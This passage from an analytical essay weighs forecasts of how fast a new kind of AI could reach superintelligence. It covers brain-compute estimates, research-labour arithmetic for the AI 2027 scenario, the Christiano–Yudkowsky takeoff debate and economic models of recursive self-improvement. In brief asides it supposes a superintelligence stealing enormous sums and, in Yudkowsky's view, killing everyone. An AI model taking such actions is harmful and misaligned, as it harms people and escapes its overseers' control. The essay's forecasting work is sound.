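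The figure itself comes from estimates of what the brain does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes starts from, counted how many signals pass through the brain's synapses each second and how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one:

10^13 to 10^15 signals a second × 1 to 100 operations each = 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second

Byrnes estimates that a program would need at most 10^14 operations a second to do what the brain does. He assumes that the brain has about 10^14 synapses, that each passes on at most one signal a second on average, and that one operation per signal is enough. He calls this upper limit very conservative because the program would only have to do the same job as the neurons, not imitate them. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that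 is multiplying them. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly took a PC a thousand times as fast, but players in the 1990s had been happy with rough imitations that ran on 25-megahertz machines. For this reason he would lower his estimate by a large factor, perhaps 100, though he says he isn't giving any justification for that number.

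Raising and educating an engineer takes about twenty years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying that time by the brain's computing speed gives the total computation in one human upbringing.

| Estimate of the brain's speed (operations a second) | Over 20 years | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12: Byrnes's upper limit, divided by 100 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 32,000 times less |
| 3 × 10^13: the speed implied by "1,000 times less than GPT-4" | 2 × 10^22 | 1,000 times less |
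| 10^14: Byrnes's upper limit | 6.3 × 10^22 | 320 times less |
| 10^17: the top of Carlsmith's range | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3 times more |

Byrnes's figure of a thousandth is therefore within his own range, but that range spans a factor of 100,000, and at the top of it nobody could train such an AI in a basement. In early 2023, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on Metaculus was that just running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3,600 gaming cards, even five years after the first demonstration of one. Byrnes suspected that many of the forecasters were imagining a larger version of today's LLMs.

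Readers also raised two problems with the hardware. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that a gaming card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment, and a card handles such scattered activity much less efficiently. The second problem is memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored one small number, an AI would need about 100 terabytes, or over 3,000 of Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 cards. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the brain's computing needs, has argued for about 1,000 processors on similar grounds. Byrnes thinks that synapses mostly take part in calculations and store very little each, and he first estimated that an adult brain holds at most ten gigabytes of information. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded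 him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more. A brain at the new limit would no longer fit on one RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his conclusion.

That conclusion was a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after people generally know how to build one. An algorithm that fits on a gaming card after three years of improvement may have needed a data centre at the start, in which case the first group to build it would have to own or rent one. Byrnes's own main worry about the estimate is that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with brute force. In his 2025 essay he expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient early, while it still seems unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run. Greenblatt instead thinks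 someone will use a huge cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train an ASI on a gaming card.

The scenario could still hold if Byrnes's estimate of the computation needed for training is much too low. A commenter estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's training run would cost $13,000. If it needed a thousand times more computation than he estimates, it would cost about $13 million, which many start-ups could raise. But researchers rarely succeed on the first try, and a hundred failed runs at that price would cost $1.3 billion. A small team therefore has a real chance only if it can do most of its experiments on a small scale.

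### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with Christiano: an algorithm that could replace most office workers would be worth trillions of dollars, so one might expect someone to have discovered it already. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive in one sudden breakthrough that people could have made years earlier, but he offers some exceptions. Luggage makers didn't sell many wheeled suitcases until the 1970s. Bitcoin combined methods that cryptographers had known for about a decade. In 2025, baseball players took up the "torpedo bat", which is thickest closer to where they usually hit the ball. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize.

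The Riemann hypothesis is a much closer comparison than the suitcase. Able people have searched for a proof for over 160 years and knew exactly what they wanted, whereas hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase. By Byrnes's own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, and so a reason to expect the new algorithm later. It doesn't suggest that there is nothing to find, since the cortex does work.

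LLMs might make the discovery themselves. Byrnes instead predicts that they will help human researchers as other tools do, such as PyTorch, a standard code library for building neural networks. He says he wouldn't much care if he were wrong, because his subject is what happens after the discovery. The comparison with PyTorch already looks weak. OpenAI estimates that its agents already complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which no code library can do. Someone else has defined most of those tasks, so completing them doesn't show that an LLM could invent a new paradigm. But if LLMs do much of the searching, the discovery will probably go to whoever can run the most copies of the best model, which would be a large company with a data centre. A world with AIs good enough to find new paradigms would also already be very different from today's.

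Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. His estimate assumes that nobody is deliberately holding the larger groups back. Byrnes allows up to two years for this jump, so he and Greenblatt differ partly because they define the scenario differently. They also disagree on substance, since Byrnes considers a sudden ASI in a world much like today's the most likely outcome. Greenblatt is more persuasive about who would reach ASI first. Large companies can hire the people behind any promising idea and give them thousands of times as much computing power, so a small team would stay ahead only if its idea looked worthless until the last moment. Byrnes thinks it would, but his evidence from the cortex and the genome doesn't show that.

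### When would it arrive?

Byrnes estimates that the new paradigm will arrive 5 to 25 years from June 2025, or between 2030 and 2050, though he adds that neither he nor anyone else really knows. To people who find this too early, he points out that LLMs did not exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. LLM developers also had to build giant data centres and train thousands of specialists along the way, and the new paradigm could use both from the start. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was still a minor field in 2012. He also rejects the argument that the brain is too complicated to understand by 2050, because an AI needs only the part that learns. Researchers would not first have to understand, for example, the circuits that control which muscles contract when a person vomits.

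He tells people who think his range is too late that a simple idea can take decades to discover, and gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, given the current progress of the researchers he follows.

One of his readers saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or even ten years if LLMs fall short of AGI. The reader argued that people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have done so well, so anyone who thinks LLMs will stall has lost the main reason to expect it soon by any route. A commenter replied that computing is becoming cheap enough, for the first time, for many groups to run experiments on the scale of a human lifetime, but still gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if LLMs stall.

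Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for an earlier date in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He addresses people who say that LLMs can never become AGI and conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. Even if they are right about LLMs, he replies, a new paradigm could come soon. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. For a wait, it gives:

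chance that the wait ends within *t* years = *t* / (*t* + *a*)

Here *a* is the number of years since the last equally important discovery. The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two such discoveries. This gives a 50% chance that we are past the middle of the gap, with less time ahead than behind, and a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter, with at most a third as much time ahead as behind. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2035. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the dates are 2031 and 2042. Alexander notes that many believers in LLMs expect AGI in about three to five years, the same period in which the formula gives a 25% chance of such a discovery.

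The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer comes after 2053, and a 25% chance that the next one as big as deep learning comes after 2074. Alexander doesn't mention these dates. He treats the law's estimates as an upper limit on the wait, because AI has far more researchers than before and will soon have AIs to help them. In his experience, a field's growth usually makes up for its easiest discoveries coming first, so the time between advances stays about the same. But his own list of discoveries has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. The recent gaps may be short because progress is faster, or because minor advances look like landmarks while they are new.

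Someone who applied the law in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have expected the next breakthrough by 1985, but it came in 2010. The law allowed a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the miss doesn't refute it, but it does show that a single gap is of little use for forecasting.

A more serious problem is that the law predicts an important discovery but not what the discovery will do. The next idea as important as the transformer could greatly improve robots and still leave AI unable to run a company. If it had a 50% chance of being the one that AGI needs, Alexander's 25% by 2029 would fall to about 12.5%. His argument does refute the people he is addressing, because the need for a new paradigm is no reason to be confident that AGI is decades away. But the argument is a weak basis for expecting AGI in any particular decade.

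Taken at face value, the formula also puts only about 40% of the probability between 2030 and 2050, whichever of the two discoveries one counts from, so Byrnes's "probably" is more confident than the formula would justify. Alexander expects a new paradigm to extend the current trend, while Byrnes expects it to break the trend and to come from people who don't need the leading companies' data centres. Alexander thinks that those companies will ignore alternatives for as long as larger LLMs keep getting better. If that stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, find one that works, and continue at the old pace from the point where LLMs stalled. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because of the need to scale up, which he says the companies have already done.

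### A milestone that might never appear

Byrnes expects no commercial use of the new AI before ASI, and so no billion-dollar company run by an AI of roughly human ability, in part because the AI's developers would not need the money. LLM developers sell each model partly because the next one costs so much to train, whereas this team could train its AI for a few thousand dollars. Byrnes thinks work on improving the AI would bring results so quickly that few engineers would spend their time on a product instead. Some developers might also hold back because they feared the AI or suspected that it was conscious. He allows that an early version might earn money in robotics. Otherwise he expects the field to resemble probabilistic programming today, a speciality with a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts that almost everyone else ignores.

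An AI could still found a company after ASI arrives. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes supposed that an ASI could earn or steal enormous sums within days or weeks. If it did what its makers wanted, they could tell it to found a company and then leave it alone, and it might well meet his criterion. But by then, nobody would learn anything new from the company about whether machines can run a business.

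This prediction depends heavily on the estimate of computing power. If training costs $13,000, the team can keep its work to itself, but if it costs $13 million and the first hundred attempts fail, the team will have investors who want a product to sell long before the AI is superhuman. Some customers would then try to run businesses with early versions of the AI, and an AI-run company could appear before ASI.

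## How long would it take to get from first useful to superhuman?

People could use an early version of a new kind of AI to run businesses only if there were a period when it was useful but not yet superhuman. Byrnes thinks there would be almost no such period. He guesses that getting from the first valuable version to ASI would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do even the upper figure in two years. By his count, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

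Byrnes starts counting when the new AI first does something "impressive and proto-AGI-ish", such as contributing to AI research, opening up a large new market or just being visibly intelligent. LLMs passed that point long ago. His range of zero to two calendar years starts at zero because a single training run might take the AI from that point to superhuman in the same week. These numbers are guesses, and he has changed them. Earlier in 2025, in an exchange with an *AI 2027* co-author, he suggested dozens or hundreds of person-years.

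### How much research does *AI 2027* involve?

In October 2027 of the scenario, an AI company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Byrnes multiplied these numbers by the length of the month:

330,000 copies × 57 × 1/12 of a year ≈ 1.6 million person-years

A hundred human researchers would need nearly 16,000 years to put in that much time. Byrnes asked what all those copies were supposed to be doing each day.

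The *AI 2027* author replied that output doesn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers. The company has 3,300 times as many researchers as a team of 100, but before counting the copies' speed, it might get only 50 times as much done. Since the copies also work 57 times as fast, the month would equal 50 × 57 / 12, or about 240 years of work by the team of 100, which the author rounded to 250.

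Economists often describe this discount with an exponent, λ:

useful work = (number of researchers)^λ × speed × time

If λ is 1, every extra researcher adds as much as the first, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing. The author's example implies a λ of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to the whole month and expresses the result as years of work by one person.

| λ | What 330,000 copies are worth | One person's work in the month |
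|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330,000 researchers | 1.6 million years |
| 0.75 | 13,800 researchers | 65,000 years |
| 0.5 | 570 researchers | 2,700 years |
| 0.25 | 24 researchers | 110 years |
| 0 | 1 researcher | 5 years |

Nobody knows the right exponent, because no organisation has ever put 330,000 researchers on one problem, but there are good reasons to expect a low one. Copies of the same model will tend to have the same ideas, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. The copies also have to share the company's computers. The author pointed out that they might do centuries of thinking in October but would have only one month of computing for their experiments.

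Amdahl's law, a related principle from computer design, is that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a researcher spends a tenth of her time waiting for experiments, thinking 57 times as fast makes her less than nine times as productive. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this problem. One of the scenario's authors replied that their analysis already allows for such bottlenecks, though with much uncertainty.

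The discount matters more than any other number in Byrnes's calculation, but it doesn't reconcile the two sides. At a λ of 0.5, the month's work is still about 90 times his upper limit of 30 person-years. The two sides also disagree about how much research remains. The *AI 2027* author estimated that people put hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years into frontier AI every year, and thought getting from important uses to ASI would probably take more than one year of progress at that rate. Allowing for diminishing returns, the author expected it to take at least thousands of person-years and probably far more. The author put a takeoff as fast as Byrnes's at roughly the 95th percentile for speed.

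One commenter offered a way for both to be right. In most LLM research, people run many experiments and learn a little from each. AIs doing this on an enormous scale might well need a million person-years, but an AI that could find a better approach might need very few. Byrnes's low number therefore assumes that the new paradigm would not need the same long series of small improvements as LLMs.

### The AlphaZero argument

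Byrnes expects most of the effort to come before anyone finds the new AI useful. LLMs became useful early because they could imitate people, but the new AI would have to develop its understanding without imitation, as AlphaZero did with Go. Most of the work on AlphaZero went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and very little more was needed to make it far better than any human. Similarly, he argues, an algorithm that can reach human understanding without copying people can keep improving with a little more engineering and a longer training run.

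He thinks any obstacle that could stop the new AI from becoming superhuman would also have stopped it from becoming useful. To be useful at all, it has to master language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't do.

His estimate depends partly on that last requirement. The better LLMs get, the more a rival has to do before anyone cares about it. If LLMs could already match a good engineer, a new kind of AI would attract notice only once it was better than a good engineer, and by then it would be much closer to ASI. Byrnes's interval would therefore shrink as LLMs improved, even if the new algorithm stayed the same. So even if his figure is correct, we might learn little from it about how quickly such an AI passes through the human range.

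Progress past human level is also unusually smooth in Go, because AlphaZero could play against itself. It always had an opponent of its own strength, and losing a game did no harm. An AI learning chemistry can read textbooks until it knows what chemists know, but after that it has to make discoveries. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that people also slow down at this point, because they learn most of what they know from others. An AI would think faster than a chemist and forget less, but it would still have to wait for some of its experiments to finish.

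### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt expects people to run weak versions of the new paradigm on huge clusters and combine them with LLMs. If they do, the paradigm will continue the existing trend instead of breaking it. In his reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that even if the brain uses little imitation, a modified version of its algorithm would probably do better if developers also trained it on an enormous amount of the best human data.

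Byrnes doubted that the mixture would help. He imagined a module in a clever person's brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation. When someone said something she didn't understand, she would repeat it instead of asking what it meant, and she would probably learn less. He also doubted that developers could improve LLMs by borrowing parts of the new design. He thought LLMs already use most of the brain's tricks that would help them, but lack the cortex's algorithm.

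His example shows that one crude form of imitation could be harmful. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from what others say and do, whether we call that imitation or prediction, and that developers need only one way to make human data help. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because developers would have years and a strong financial incentive to look for one.

Greenblatt then quantified the AlphaZero comparison in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone's skill is from the average. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone four above ranks about 60th, and the best person is roughly five above. Go has fewer serious players, so he put its best player at 4.5. He counted a program as skilled at 2 and far superhuman at 7.5, a difference of 5.5 standard deviations.

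Greenblatt's evidence came from one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from about the strength of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of roughly 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times as much computing. That is more than four standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing. He lowered the rate to between two and four because comparing two moments in a single run can make progress look faster than it is. On that basis, he estimated that going from skilled to far superhuman took 30 to 300 times as much computing.

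Greenblatt expects AI in general to gain less. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), his essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. He based the estimate partly on exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 and used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 models each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and o3 used about ten times as much computing as o1. He warns that the margin of error is huge. Comparisons of people's brain size and IQ would suggest a gain of two to six standard deviations, and exams may not measure the skills that make a good scientist or founder.

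If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations takes 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times as much effective compute. The table converts this to calendar time using Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Its last column instead assumes that a developer buys more computing, starting from the $13,000 that Byrnes's training run would cost at 2025 prices.

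| Gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 5.5 standard deviations | Time at 15-fold a year | Cost of the final run, starting from $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Go, upper estimate) | 24 times | 14 months | $0.3 million |
| 2 (Go, lower estimate) | 560 times | 2 years 4 months | $7 million |
| 1.2 (Greenblatt's expectation) | 38,000 times | 3 years 11 months | $500 million |

If the first version already needs the largest clusters in the world, as Greenblatt expects, nobody can buy 38,000 times as much computing. Developers would have to wait for better chips and algorithms, which would take about four years at the present pace. They would wait less if AI took over the research. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. If that growth were steady, the wait would be about nine months.

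If the first version runs on ten data-centre chips, as Byrnes expects, a large company could scale it up immediately. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could do 38,000 times the work of Byrnes's training run in a little over seven months. Greenblatt's pessimistic rate of improvement is therefore compatible with a takeoff of less than a year, provided Byrnes is right about how little compute the algorithm needs. But the company with the cluster would take the last step, since a small team could pay for it only if the new AI improved as quickly as the Go programs did.

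Even the four-year version leaves little time for an AI of human ability to build a billion-dollar company. At Greenblatt's expected rate, the AI would go from skilled to the level of the best human in about 21 months, while Groupon took three years to reach $1 billion in annual revenue. If a skilled AI founded a company, a superhuman successor would probably take over before the company reached that size.

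### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Greenblatt's argument follows Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which argued that merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. The weaker AI might make the world economy grow by 50% a year, and the stronger by 100%. ASI would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed beyond recognition. Christiano's test for this is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

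Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's response from September 2021 and the conversation that followed. He expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an ASI killed everyone. If the ASI converting the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling of output, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

He accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that their effects are proportional to how complete they are. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started, it was almost working but produced no chain reaction. The Wright brothers did not build an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast before they built their first successful one. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's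 value.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so it could miss a small change that made a big difference. Engineers are trying to make AI useful, he argued, so they will find and sell the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky thought this was wishful. He thought the human case showed that a small change to a brain can open up many abilities at once, and that engineers could stumble on such a change just as evolution did.

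Christiano's point about motive is strong when customers will pay for the intermediate versions. An AI that does half of a programmer's job sells well, whereas a reactor just short of a chain reaction is worthless as a source of power. Yudkowsky's examples show that a technology *can* have a sharp threshold, and he is right that nobody can rule one out from general principles, but the examples don't show that thresholds are common. Amazon in fact had many smaller predecessors in online bookselling, which were useful to their customers but never reached a tenth of its size.

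Yudkowsky had a different objection to measuring any of this by economic output. He argued that regulators and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from having much effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't get it to patients noticeably sooner, because trials and approvals take up nearly all the time. This is a serious weakness in Christiano's test. If AI's abilities grew gradually for ten years but laws and habits kept it out of most work, output might never double in four years. This would look like a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved slowly.

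In 2023, Christiano suggested a way to update on the evidence without waiting for output to double. Suppose that someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's yearly revenue just before it could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue had already passed the first two steps, reaching about $1 billion. That ruled out a third of the fast scenarios, so the odds should have shifted towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. The roughly $135 billion that press reports imply for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is 69% of the way up the same scale, which raises the factor to 3.2 and would move someone from even odds to about 76% for a slow takeoff. In 2025, Greenblatt put the factor at about two, mainly because of the huge investment in AI.

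The calculation is a useful argument against Yudkowsky's 2021 position, because he did not expect AI to earn much before the end. It is hardly an argument against Byrnes's position, because he expects LLMs to be better, cheaper and far more widespread by the time the new paradigm takes off. High revenue from LLMs therefore fits his forecast as well as it fits Christiano's. Only revenue from the new kind of AI would count against him, and there is none yet.

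### What would hold it back?

Byrnes ends by challenging anyone who expects a slow takeoff to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but still keep it from becoming ASI after hundreds of person-years of work. His opponents can reply that developers will already have used any easy improvement, such as running more copies or a bigger network, to make a weaker AI useful. But they can't say that about every improvement, he argues, because a slow takeoff requires at least one to be hard.

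One possible reason for a long gap is that many ideas are still missing. One of Byrnes's readers imagined that 20 innovations would be needed. After finding eight, researchers might have an AI that works like an unskilled person or costs a fortune to run, and then spend years on the other 12. Byrnes replies that the AI would not be impressive without the missing parts. He adds that once researchers understand the outline, they can look up the details in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. His first reply works only if nearly every part is essential, which he has not shown. The papers may also help less than he hopes, since neuroscientists have had them for years without finding the outline.

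Experiments in the real world are a weaker candidate. Some of Byrnes's critics argue that even a brilliant AI would need a year or more of physical trials to develop a radically new technology, and would depend on human suppliers and power stations in the meantime. They may well be right, but this would limit what an ASI could do in its first year, not how soon it appeared. Byrnes defines ASI by how well it works things out, so a system could qualify without having built anything. The delay would matter more for a company, because an ASI that needed factories would have to wait for someone to build them.

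The history of game programs suggests that the range of human skill may be wide. Chess programs took 30 years to get from amateur to champion. Mac Hack VI played in human tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaGo Zero covered much of the same range in Go within 25 hours. The times differ because the first is how long researchers took to improve their methods, and the second is how long a finished method took to train. Byrnes assumes that the new AI will first impress people when its method is nearly finished. Greenblatt expects the first impressive version to be more like Mac Hack, with much of the research still to come.

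Greenblatt's own answer to the challenge is the best one. The first version that matches top experts might be so inefficient that it needs a thousand times as much computing as a human upbringing. On a giant cluster it would do valuable work and already be better than people at some tasks, but its developers could not make it much larger or run many copies until they had better algorithms or more chips. This satisfies both of Byrnes's conditions, but he expects developers to have removed the inefficiency by then. In a February 2026 essay on LLMs' algorithms, he also argued that LLMs' long series of efficiency gains came mostly from their dependence on data and computing, a dependence his new AI would not share.

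Developers who can already rent a giant cluster have less reason to make a promising algorithm efficient before they use it, and LLM companies have not waited for that efficiency. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a thousandfold shortfall would take about two and a half years to close. A thousand researchers would put in about 2,500 person-years over that time, which is some 80 times Byrnes's upper limit and about a six-hundredth of the person-years he counts in a single month of *AI 2027*.

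## Would AI that does AI research bring a rapid takeoff?

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI, but many people who build LLMs think today's kind could produce one by automating AI research. On this view, an AI company automates its own research first, because it owns the code and the computers and can quickly test whether a change improves a model. Its AI researchers then build better AI researchers, and eventually models that can do other work, including running a firm. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it was much less clear whether the speed-up would sustain itself or help an AI run a company.

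### When does progress feed on itself?

The standard model is about software efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally able model with half the computing power. It assumes that doubling efficiency also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number *r* determines how much efficiency each addition to research brings:

efficiency = (total research done so far)^*r*

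Suppose that *r* is 1.2 and that the AIs take four months to double the total amount of research. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3, so the company has 2.3 times as many AI researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes in 2/2.3 = 0.87 times as long, or about three and a half months. Every later doubling is shorter in the same proportion, so the times add up to a finite number:

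4 months × (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ...) = 4 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 31 months

Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 31 months. That can't happen, so the formula must fail before then, though perhaps only after enormous progress. If *r* is 0.8 instead, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.74 while the research needed doubles, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

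| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings of research | Growth in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 81 months | 256-fold |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 23 months | 4,096-fold |

These results depend on the strong assumptions that AIs do all the research, that copies of the same AI don't get in one another's way, that the company never buys another chip, and that *r* stays the same even as the easy discoveries run out.

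### Is *r* above 1?

Economists have no data on AIs doing all of a company's research, so they estimate *r* from the years when people did it. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, the dividing line.

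The nine economists behind that paper say their inputs are very uncertain. The published estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research effort tripled each year, these estimates would imply an *r* between 0.37 and 2.1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who modelled the same feedback in 2025, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. So the historical record doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

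Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a separate estimate by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the example with *r* at 1.2, each doubling also took twice as much research as the last, but the workforce grew faster than the difficulty.

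Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that AIs do all the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests. Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With *r* at 1, progress would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

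They put the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

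The economists think the staff exaggerated, in which case the feedback was weaker still. But their conclusion also depends on *r*. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1, and the feedback calculated from the same survey is about 18% above the level at which it sustains itself. They also expect each point to become more valuable as models improve, so a past average can understate the present. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

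Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* is more sceptical. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.8. He also cites OpenAI's own data, in which agents reliably complete only short pieces of research. In September 2026 he argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR's study of Anthropic contradicted this two months later. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

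### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

An automated researcher could produce many ideas quickly, but the company would still need chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest for experiments.

The economists measure an input's importance by its share of the cost. They cite another estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises effort by only 26%, and it would take three such increases to double it. An *r* of 1.2 would in practice become 0.4, and progress would slow quickly. The process would need an *r* above 3 to sustain itself on labour alone.

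The main reply is that better algorithms also make the supply of chips go further. If each experiment needs half as much computing, the company can run twice as many, which restores the feedback to full strength. This works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore help only at great scale, where testing takes a lot of computing. Two of the economists tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

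Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects automation to bring a radical speed-up. He says AIs already work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop at night or at weekends, so each could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AIs made very fast progress by being persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. But an AI can check a proof on an ordinary computer, whereas testing an idea for training a frontier model may take thousands of chips for weeks. Patel's multiple of 50 is plausible for improvements that researchers can test with little compute, but it is much too high for the rest.

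Companies can also buy more chips, and better AI brings in the revenue to pay for them. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This economic feedback is slower than software feedback because factories and power stations take years to build. Construction also needs public consent, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

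The most direct evidence on these limits comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of the limits from the published version.

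### Easy gains and hard ones

The parts of research that AIs can't do may also come to limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law suggests. Suppose that training a model consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AIs can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate all the computing in that step, the total falls by only half. Other improvements have a natural limit. If a program already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the tasks AIs have not learned to do.

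In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and picks the low-hanging fruit first. Two tests of AI's ability to speed up the training of small language models fit this pattern.

In Anthropic's test, a model has to make a training program run as fast as possible. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the program had plenty of room for improvement.

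METR instead used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. At that stage, each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and that the models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that spending the same sum on people would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

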